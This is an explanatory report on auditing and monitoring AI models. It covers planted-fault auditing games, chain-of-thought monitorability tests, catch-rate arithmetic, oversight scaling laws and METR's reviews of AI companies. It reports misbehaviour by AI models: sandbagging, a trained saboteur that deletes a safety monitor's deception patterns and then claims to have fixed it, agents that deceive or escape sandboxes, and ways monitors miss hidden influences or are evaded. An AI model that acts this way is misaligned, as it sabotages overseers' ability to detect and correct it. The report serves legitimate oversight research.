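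Shenoy and colleagues tried to get the model to supply the hypothesis itself, using an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its own trained behaviour. They trained one on hundreds of models with known behaviours, then attached it to new ones. They report that the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues' own figure for text completion is 58%, which would reduce the adapter's lead to one percentage point.

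The adapter also helped with some harder cases. With it, the rebuilt reward-model sycophant described 16 of its 52 habits, compared with only two without it, but never the goal behind them. On AISI's two sandbaggers, 33% of the adapter's answers described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on AuditBench models with other faults. One such answer therefore roughly doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging, which is useful but far from conclusive. The test was also not blind, because Shenoy and colleagues chose a version of the adapter that they had found to work better on these models.

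AuditBench contains no fault-free models, so it can't measure false alarms. With ten guesses allowed, a success rate of 58% means the right answer was somewhere on a list of mostly wrong guesses 58% of the time. A real auditor would have to investigate the whole list.

Other white-box tools are still being developed, including natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into sentences. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether these autoencoders could reveal knowledge that a model had not stated, show whether a hint had misled it, and catch it silently making something up. Results on all the tests improved early in the autoencoders' training, but further training made some of them worse. Toolmakers who don't test on audits could therefore make a tool less useful to auditors while believing they had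 improved it.

### Saboteurs that did not hide

Anthropic has also tested a version of the audit it performs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and included two benign variants in the test. When a user asked one saboteur to repair a crashing safety monitor, the model deleted the patterns the monitor used to detect deception and reported that it had fixed the problem.

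Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. A researcher then had two hours to judge the five models, and he judged all of them correctly. The automated report and scores alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had correctly flagged individual acts of sabotage by the other two, but its overall summaries omitted them, and they didn't stand out in the average scores because the benign variants also misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

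Catching all three saboteurs is good evidence that such an audit can work on a strong model, but it is compatible, at the 95% level, with a catch rate as low as 37%. The task was also easier because the saboteurs had no training in evading audits, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch. A model that recognizes an audit might be too, and Anthropic has studied how easy it is to distinguish Petri's transcripts from real use.

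### Planted faults and natural ones

Developers want to find faults that nobody planted. It isn't obvious whether these are easier or harder to detect than planted ones, but there are reasons to expect them to be harder. Red teams usually add a fault by briefly training the model on one subject, which can leave a distinctive trace. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a model's weights before and after such training and finds that the changes in behaviour are concentrated along a single direction. A fault that develops over the whole of training may leave no such simple trace, and there may be no clean earlier version of the model to compare it with.

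Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects how easily a planted fault is found in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often. White-box tools still gave very different results. Mixing the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise, often made it harder to find. Passing the quirk to a second model through the first model's answers usually made it much harder to find.

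Introspection adapters also worked less well on faults that were already in the model when the adapter was trained. When Shenoy and colleagues planted a fault after training the adapter, the model described it in 22% or 26% of its answers, depending on the fault. When the fault was there before they trained the adapter, the figures fell to 8% and 10%. A developer looking for a natural fault in its main model would be training the adapter on a model that already had the fault.

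But crude training can also make planted faults artificially hard to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that such training often damages a model's general abilities. The logit lens, a simple white-box tool that translates a model's internal activity into the words it points towards, tended to reveal more about models that had kept their abilities. In a separate set of medical models, those with a racial bias revealed more about it if they had kept more of their medical knowledge, but those with a gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the damage caused the differences.

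A fault planted by a red team may also be harder to detect than one that arises naturally. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models to underperform without reasoning about it, but a model that had to work out when to underperform might do so in its chain of thought, where a monitor could read it.

It also matters whether a model can describe its own fault. Taylor, writing in a personal capacity in May 2026, judged that auditors can usually find a planted goal if the model is aware of it, but that faults outside a model's awareness are usually much harder to catch. His examples were backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour, and the hardest sandbaggers. Prefilling and introspection adapters both work by getting a model to report what it knows about itself. Many AuditBench models readily admitted their faults before they were trained to hide them, so the benchmark's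 success rates are a better guide to faults that a model knows about.

Results from Wang and colleagues' medical models support this view. They trained the models to favour certain answers according to a patient's race, sex or age, without training them to explain why. An agent using only black-box methods did better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. A bias that a model picked up from skewed medical records might never appear in its reasoning, even if the model had no tendency to hide anything.

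Audits of real models also find faults that nobody planted. Anthropic's agents found several notable behaviours in Claude 4 models, including a tendency to drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. Anthropic could not calculate a success rate from these discoveries because it did not know how many other faults the models had.

### Whether stronger models are harder to audit

Audit success rates don't yet show a clear trend as the audited models become stronger. AISI's blue team judged two of five models correctly in a game where the sandbagging models were based on Llama 3.3 70B, and Anthropic's auditor later got five out of five on variants of the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. But AISI's red team worked hard to hide the faults it planted, and Anthropic's did not. Agents' success rate rose from 42% in Anthropic's hidden-goal game to 59% on AuditBench, but the faults,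 tools and scoring rules all changed, so better tools or easier faults could explain the rise.

Shenoy and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They trained introspection adapters for three sizes of the Qwen3 model and tested them on faults similar to those the adapters were trained on. Accuracy rose from 37.7% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for the one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, models of every size described their faults less than 10% of the time. Larger models are therefore not necessarily harder to audit, at least if they are not trying to hide anything. All three models are small by current standards, and a stronger model might also be better at concealment.

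A series of auditing games could settle the question if the faults stayed the same while the models changed. Each time a developer trained a new model, a red team would plant the same faults in copies of it, using several training methods and checking that each fault appeared about as often as before. The team would also include benign models with distracting habits, as AISI did, and some faults that toolmakers had never seen. Two auditors would then examine every model within a fixed budget. The first would be the same agent in every round, to show whether the models were becoming harder to audit. The second would be the best available combination of people, agents and tools. If the first auditor's success rate fell while the second's held steady, with no rise in false alarms, auditing would be keeping pace with these faults.

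Such a series would need to be much larger than the games so far. Each round would need about 170 independent faulty models to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 45%. Reusing the same faults would reduce that number, because researchers could compare results fault by fault. Repeated attempts on the same model would not count as independent, just as METR's repeated runs of a task do not. AuditBench has only 14 different faults.

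## Measured performance of monitors

Researchers can measure a monitor's performance much more precisely than success in auditing games. An auditing game produces one verdict per model, so its success rates rest on small samples. A monitor produces a verdict on every action or transcript, so researchers can test it thousands of times on a single model, although they usually have to stage the misbehaviour themselves.

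### What a monitor reads

The simplest monitor reads only an agent's actions and final answers. If a coding agent deletes a database, the command appears in the log regardless of the agent's intent. Taylor describes such monitoring as a minimum for oversight that is not sufficient on its own. It works best when the action is obviously incriminating, but an edit that weakens a security check may look like an ordinary mistake.

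A monitor that also reads the chain of thought can sometimes tell why the agent made the edit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, argues for this kind of monitoring. Its main argument is that models sometimes have to write their reasoning down. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed series of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only through the text the model writes, so a long enough series of reasoning steps must pass through that text. Models also tend to reason in writing when they don't need to, but they could lose that habit.

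Korbak and colleagues acknowledge limits to the argument. The written reasoning may look harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the model, and some dangerous actions require little reasoning. Whether reasoning is readable also depends on how developers build and train models, and Taylor considers it likely to become less readable.

A monitor can instead use a probe on the model's internal activity, which requires white-box access but doesn't depend on what the model writes. Taylor reports that developers are starting to use simple probes in their products. But most published measurements are of monitors that read text.

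### Catch rates and false alarms

To test a monitor, researchers collect transcripts they know to be harmful or harmless. The monitor typically gives each one a suspicion score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The catch rate is the share of harmful transcripts that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

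Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose that a company's agents take a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and that its monitor has a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%:

- harmful actions caught: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- harmful actions missed: 100 − 90 = 10
- false alarms: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are real = 90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

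About one alarm in twelve is real. At ten minutes per alarm, a person needs about 180 hours to check them all. If the developer then makes the agents safer, so that only 10 actions in a million are harmful, the same monitor catches 9 and still raises about 1,000 false alarms. Only one alarm in 112 is then real, and reviewers may find it harder to take each one seriously.

Experiments often allow more false alarms than a company could handle. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag 5% of innocent runs. That rate is reasonable for comparing monitors, but across a million innocent actions it would produce about 50,000 false alarms. Measuring a much lower rate takes more data. By the 3/n rule, researchers need about 3,000 innocent transcripts with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

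The number of false alarms a company can tolerate also depends on how it responds to them. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with a high false-alarm rate can still be useful if the response takes few resources, as when the model is made to generate another answer.

OpenAI combines the two rates in a score called g-mean²:

g-mean² = catch rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and so does one that flags nothing. The monitor in the example scores 0.90. If its false-alarm rate were 5%, it would raise fifty times as many false alarms but still score 0.86. The score is therefore better for comparing how monitorable different models are than for deciding whether a company's reviewers could handle the number of alarms.

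### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI summarises in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), has the most extensive set of tests, with 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the change affected the answer. Others use problems with few valid solutions and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. A third group measures a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and tests whether the monitor can predict it.

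OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that read only actions and answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) put the overall g-mean² at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. One clear exception was very low monitorability on a test of whether models change their behaviour to please the user.

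Monitorability improved when models reasoned for longer. Asking a model a follow-up question about its behaviour also helped, more because of the new reasoning it wrote than because of its reply. But *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model became less monitorable on most kinds of task when researchers let it write longer responses during reinforcement learning. Both results can be true, because a finished model that writes more gives the monitor more evidence, while a tight limit during training may teach a model to make each sentence more informative.

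The effect of model size is less clear. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI trained a series of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match the capability of a large one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this takes a "monitorability tax". However, it trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

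Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MonitorBench*, tested models on 1,514 items across 19 tasks and found that more capable models tended to be harder to monitor. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) found that, across 25 open-weight models, answers depended more on the written reasoning steps as models grew, though the increase eventually levelled off. These findings could both be true, because a model may rely heavily on the steps it writes and still leave out the influence a monitor is looking for.

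In OpenAI's data from two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early in training and then changed little. These runs don't rule out a decline with much more reinforcement learning. Results may also differ between developers, because *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that the gains depend on the training data. OpenAI also found that models have less control over the content of their reasoning after more reinforcement learning, though larger models have more control.

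### Problems with the tests

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI traced an apparent fall in monitorability late in a training run to noise in one of its tests. The test measured whether monitors could detect sandbagging, using 30 runs of each problem under each condition. Chance alone makes the condition meant to cause sandbagging appear to have an effect on about half of the problems where it has none. OpenAI's original method kept those problems, so it penalised monitors for missing sandbagging that had not happened.

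The revised method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the other 40% to score the monitor. From about step 600 of the training run, fewer than a tenth of the problems qualified, too few for OpenAI to report a score. The apparent fall was an artefact, but this test does not show whether monitorability changed after that point.

Other developers would face the same shortage. A 2026 critique on the online forum LessWrong describes an attempt to run OpenAI's hint-based tests on three DeepSeek models. On average, only 3% to 24% of the problems qualified, depending on the model and dataset. The qualifying problems also differed between models, so a difference in scores could come from the problems rather than the models.

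These tests are also hard to score. If a model gives the hinted answer in 30% of runs without the hint and 60% of runs with it, the hint accounts for half of the hinted answers in the second set, but nobody can tell which half. OpenAI gives the monitor a perfect catch rate if it flags at least half of the answers in that set, even if the hint didn't cause the ones it flags.

The critique also questions how OpenAI identifies cheating. One group of coding tasks sets limits that are supposed to be impossible to meet, so any model that passes is presumed to have cheated. For one task, OpenAI's method took a reference solution of 1,317 characters and set the limit at 96, but a DeepSeek model wrote a valid solution in 93. A monitor that correctly called this solution honest would lose marks. The score on such tasks varied by about 17 percentage points depending on which cases the researchers counted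 as cheating.

Many tests are also too easy. *When "Just Read the Chain of Thought" Fails* reports that current models have saturated the existing monitoring benchmarks. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* provides nine harder tasks, on which both the best text monitors and human reviewers often did no better than chance. The tasks deliberately focus on cases where the reasoning omits or misrepresents what drives the behaviour, so the results show where this kind of monitoring fails, not how often it fails in normal use.

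Catch rates are also harder to calculate when models behave better, because researchers have fewer examples of misbehaviour. Measuring the reasoning text itself avoids this problem. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer (coverage). Several frontier models scored highly on both. These ratings describe how models reason by default, and Emmons and colleagues recommend separate stress tests for models that might try to evade a monitor.

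OpenAI has promised to report monitorability in the system cards of its future frontier reasoning models, and has added results to several earlier cards. If it keeps using the same tests, outsiders will be able to track how monitorability changes across its models. Comparing companies will be harder. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators and finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each disclose only some of them.

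### Influences that models do not mention

In many tests of monitors, researchers tell the model to hide something and the model repeats the instruction in its reasoning, which may make the monitor look better than it is. Duzan and Stickland measured the difference by testing the same influence with and without an instruction to hide it. In one task, a user choosing a flight mentions in passing that people have criticised an airline's labour practices. In the matching version, the user tells the model to act on that fact without mentioning it. The other tasks involved rating work or people, answering exam questions and writing code.

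A monitor based on GPT-5 read the reasoning of seven models. When the user gave an explicit instruction, it detected 60% to 94% of the cases in which the model's behaviour changed. When the influence was implicit, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four tasks, 11 points lower in a third, and nearly the same in coding. The g-mean² scores for implicit influence were 0.16 for everyday choices, 0.18 for exam questions, 0.49 for ratings and 0.81 for coding, so a single average would hide large differences between tasks.

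The researchers made the monitor's task easier by telling it exactly which influence to look for. Ordinary instructions from a developer could make detection even harder. When the researchers told models to keep to relevant considerations, the detection rate for implicit influence on everyday choices fell from 16% to 5%, although irrelevant details still influenced the models.

Duzan and Stickland also tested the argument that models must write down difficult reasoning. They rewrote some of the passing remarks so that a model had to connect several facts before it could act on them. Detection in everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%. This supports the argument, but the monitor still missed about half the cases.

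The influences in this study were mostly small biases, and for the Claude models the monitor could read only summaries of the reasoning. A model with a harmful aim of its own would not exactly match either test condition, because it would have no instruction to repeat but would probably have more to reason about than a passing remark.

### When the watched model is stronger

If developers trust only an older or weaker model to act as monitor, the monitor's disadvantage may grow as agents improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. They had models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control. Each model received one rating as an overseer, E_G, and another as an opponent, E_H. The overseer's predicted chance of winning is

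P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. An overseer rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%. Engels and colleagues then plotted these game ratings against each model's general Elo rating, which came from a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. The slopes show whether general ability helps overseers or their opponents more.

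Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how well a weak model could oversee one with a general rating 400 points higher. The estimates assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a still stronger one. Every step must succeed, so two steps that each have a 70% chance of success have a 49% chance of both succeeding. For each game, they chose the number of steps that gave the best result.

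| Game | Task of the overseer | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret opponent among the players | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
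| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Overseers improve, opponents stay roughly level | 9.4% |

In Debate, the judge was right 51.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, and so learned almost nothing from the debate. Debate's score is much higher than the other games' only because a guess is right half the time. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often because more of their faulty programs worked as intended. Among programs that worked, the overseer was no more likely to miss a fault from a stronger model than from a weaker one.

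The estimates rely on simple games, straight-line fits and the assumption that steps are independent. They are too uncertain to forecast control over real agents, but they show that success can depend as much on the task as on the difference in ability.

METR's January 2026 study tested monitors in a setting closer to real agent work. It gave each agent one of six main tasks and one of nine secret side tasks, and monitors had to notice that the agent was doing something besides the main task. Models with longer time horizons were better monitors, but they were also better at completing side tasks undetected. When monitors couldn't read the agent's reasoning, agents completed a larger share of side tasks undetected the longer their time horizon was relative to the monitor's.

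If that relationship holds for newer models, a company that improves its agents but keeps the same monitor will catch less and less. Upgrading both at the same rate would keep the ratio constant. But METR used few tasks and made little effort to get the best performance from either agents or monitors. It also found no convincing link between the length of a task and how easily monitors caught the agent.

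In runs where GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught an average of 52% without access to its reasoning and 80% with it. The difference was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because monitors already caught it very often. OpenAI found that longer thinking improved a monitor's accuracy faster when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought, so a weaker monitor may be able to partly compensate with more computing time.

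### How far monitors fall below the possible

A monitor may miss a harmful act because it overlooked the evidence or because the transcript contained none. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) separates these causes by calculating the best accuracy any monitor could reach with the same information. The monitor shortfall is the difference between that limit and the monitor's actual accuracy. Xu calls it the "oversight gap", a term Chan and colleagues use for a different quantity.

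Xu uses balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of harmless cases that the monitor passes. Guessing gives 50%. The limit is

best attainable accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different harmful and harmless transcripts look. It is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

In the main experiment, an assistant serves several customers, and the monitor must decide whether its reply contains another customer's data. If the assistant gives the wrong customer's address, the reply looks normal and no monitor can beat 50%. If it gives a blood group as a delivery address, the mistake is obvious, and a 20-line program scores 100%. Nine language models averaged 60.9% on these obvious mistakes, and the best reached 70%.

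Much of the shortfall arose because the instructions did not specify what to check. When Xu added one sentence asking whether the value was of the right kind for the field, the average for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of their shortfall. A monitor's measured accuracy may therefore depend heavily on the wording of its instructions.

Xu detected no link between the size of the shortfall and the models' capability. The rank correlation was 0.15, but with nine models it would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so Xu could easily have missed a moderate link. The models were also fairly old, up to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. METR tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 on a task that required following an agent's work, and did find that stronger models were better monitors. Xu's result is a reason not to assume that a stronger monitor will make good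 use of obvious evidence, but it doesn't show that capability is irrelevant.

When a single reply contains no evidence of a leak, the monitor needs more information. One solution is to repeat the request after changing the other customer's data and see whether the answer changes. Xu tested whether monitors also needed a rule telling them how to compare the answers:

| What the monitor had | Accuracy without a rule | Accuracy with a rule |
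|---|---|---|
| One reply | 50.5% | 50.4%, when told to imagine a second run |
| Replies from two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One reply and the customer's true data | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run did not help, because the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. In a test of whether a model changed its verdict to agree with the user, monitors using two runs and a rule averaged 83.9% accuracy, with individual monitors ranging from 50% to 100%. Sandbagging and evaluation awareness also involve a difference between two conditions, so monitors may need paired runs to detect them, but Xu did not test either.

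Comparing runs can also cause false alarms, because harmless wording can change from one run to the next. The monitor has to distinguish those changes from leaks. When Xu's monitors compared only the requested piece of data, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that data but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they compared the whole reply, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of harmless replies.

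## Independent assessments inside AI companies

In most experiments on monitors, researchers stage the misbehaviour and choose the monitor. Whether a company's monitors would catch misbehaviour by its own agents depends on facts that only the company has, such as which agents it runs, what they can access and who responds to alerts. METR got some of these facts twice in 2026, first from four companies and then from Anthropic alone.

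### Why the company matters as well as the model

A pre-release evaluation examines a model shortly before the public gets it, when the company's staff may already have been using it for some time and may also have a stronger one. In August, Anthropic disclosed two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), staff "heavily used" the more capable one, Model 2, to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Model 2 could have quietly weakened a security check or corrupted a training run before any pre-release evaluation, and there might have been no such evaluation if Anthropic had decided never to release it.

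Testing only the model would also miss changes in how the company uses it, such as letting agents merge code without human review or exempting a busy team from monitoring.

METR therefore assessed companies over a fixed period rather than models at launch. In its progress report, METR argues that repeating such assessments is a much more promising way to judge misalignment risk than examining a single model at release. The broad access also let METR bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. An evaluator who has seen only the public model always has to allow for the possibility that the company has a better one internally.

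METR recommends that future assessments examine three questions: what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of something worse; whether internal agents could get away with serious harm; and how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities. METR's first round of assessments dealt mostly with the agents' conduct and the safeguards around them, while its second dealt mainly with the speed-up.

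### What four companies showed METR

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first round, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast capabilities were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved what could become public, and METR used this material in its *Frontier Risk Report* on all four.

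METR asked whether the agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. Agents would need all three, so strong evidence that they lacked any one would have been enough to dismiss the risk.

To assess whether AI agents had the means for a rogue deployment, METR used four of its own benchmarks, two others, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, as in rebuilding an existing program or looking for vulnerabilities. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling an adversary, which a rogue deployment would need to survive once people started looking for it.

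In assessing motive, METR put little weight on propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment and relied more on incidents, which it took from system cards, private reports by the companies and cases of cheating in its own tasks. It rated each incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for instance by breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Deceptiveness is how much the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. An agent that escaped its sandbox and openly reported it would score high only for overreach, while one that invented a test result without leaving its assigned folder would score high only for deceptiveness.

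METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives, because an agent that cheats to finish a task may want extra computing power for a few hours but has little reason to keep that power hidden for months. But METR could count only incidents that someone had noticed and reported, and a company with poor monitoring would have fewer to report.

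In its work on opportunity, METR concluded from information the companies shared that none of their most capable models could carry out long chains of serial reasoning without a chain of thought. No public test could have established this, because it depends on how a model is built, and companies keep much of that secret. METR also examined how well models performed on four benchmarks without reasoning. The companies stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, which is harder for an outsider to check.

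METR concluded that monitoring agents' reasoning was likely to work, but it was less impressed by the companies' existing monitoring systems. These had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied, and their catch rate cannot be calculated without a count of the instances they missed. In a red-teaming exercise inside Anthropic, a METR researcher playing an AI model got past the existing monitors with modest effort, though METR thinks this would be very hard for current models because monitors would also read their planning.

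Overall, METR judged that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR did not report that any agents had started a rogue deployment.

The reassuring part of this conclusion depends on what AI systems cannot yet do, and METR wrote in May that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. The argument also assumes that the company is already investigating. An active investigation begins only when someone suspects something, so a small deployment that never set off an alarm would not prompt one.

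Readers of the report can't tell which company had the weakest monitoring, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies and let them anonymise information. METR said that, apart from what the report noted, it knew of no redacted information that was important to its conclusions. But any company could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, so the pilot could not be relied on to expose a company with something serious to hide.

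### Anthropic's case on misalignment

METR's second round, from August to October, began two days before Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report. METR reviewed the report's sections on misalignment and automated research, but not the one on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment since February and, according to SiliconANGLE, attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

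The section on misalignment rests on eight claims, which Anthropic holds with varying confidence. It considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. If a model did, Anthropic thinks safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, compared with "likely" for misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. The argument about the worst case therefore depends more on the misalignment being absent than on monitors catching it. The evidence that it is absent includes experience with earlier models and an alignment assessment, but Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

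Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of this section on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.

This kind of review can't establish whether the company's evidence is right. Anthropic's report has a long appendix on internal monitoring that covers automated checks after the fact, sandboxing, and classifiers that block actions as they happen. To find out whether those systems work as described, METR would have needed to test them or examine their logs.

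People with less access also criticized the argument. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged. He also thinks it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the main threat models.

### The threshold for automated research

METR had much more information when it reviewed the section on automated research. It had already reviewed the February version of that section and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered a survey of Anthropic's staff weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that the February report relied substantially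 on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability, and said it had not reviewed whether omitting that evidence was appropriate.

METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, along with extensive other company data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

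These two judgements are compatible because the threshold concerns the pace of progress, so a company could cross it while its current models were still unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Crossing it is a reason to prepare for greater risk. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect its overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research, and not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

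In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

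A difference of 0.03 is far too small to matter given the uncertainty in such an estimate. The public wording left out how close Anthropic thought it was to its own threshold. Anthropic had also changed the threshold since its February report, so METR's two reviews measure the company against different thresholds.

By the autumn, Anthropic's public position had moved closer to METR's. In its filing to sell shares, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her personal view is that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

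### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

Cotra relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on the same day as its review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

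The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
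| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval is too narrow because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include in the fit. Most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR said the lower figure of 1.4 might have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later increase look larger.

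The published figures are too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold of two, which lies well inside the interval. METR's judgement also relies on evidence that METR could not publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with the judgement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at released models could see a one-off jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Including unreleased models makes that interpretation much harder to defend. METR could place these models on the same timeline as the public ones because Anthropic told it when most employees first got access to each. Outsiders who saw only the releases would have noticed the change in pace later, if at all.

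METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

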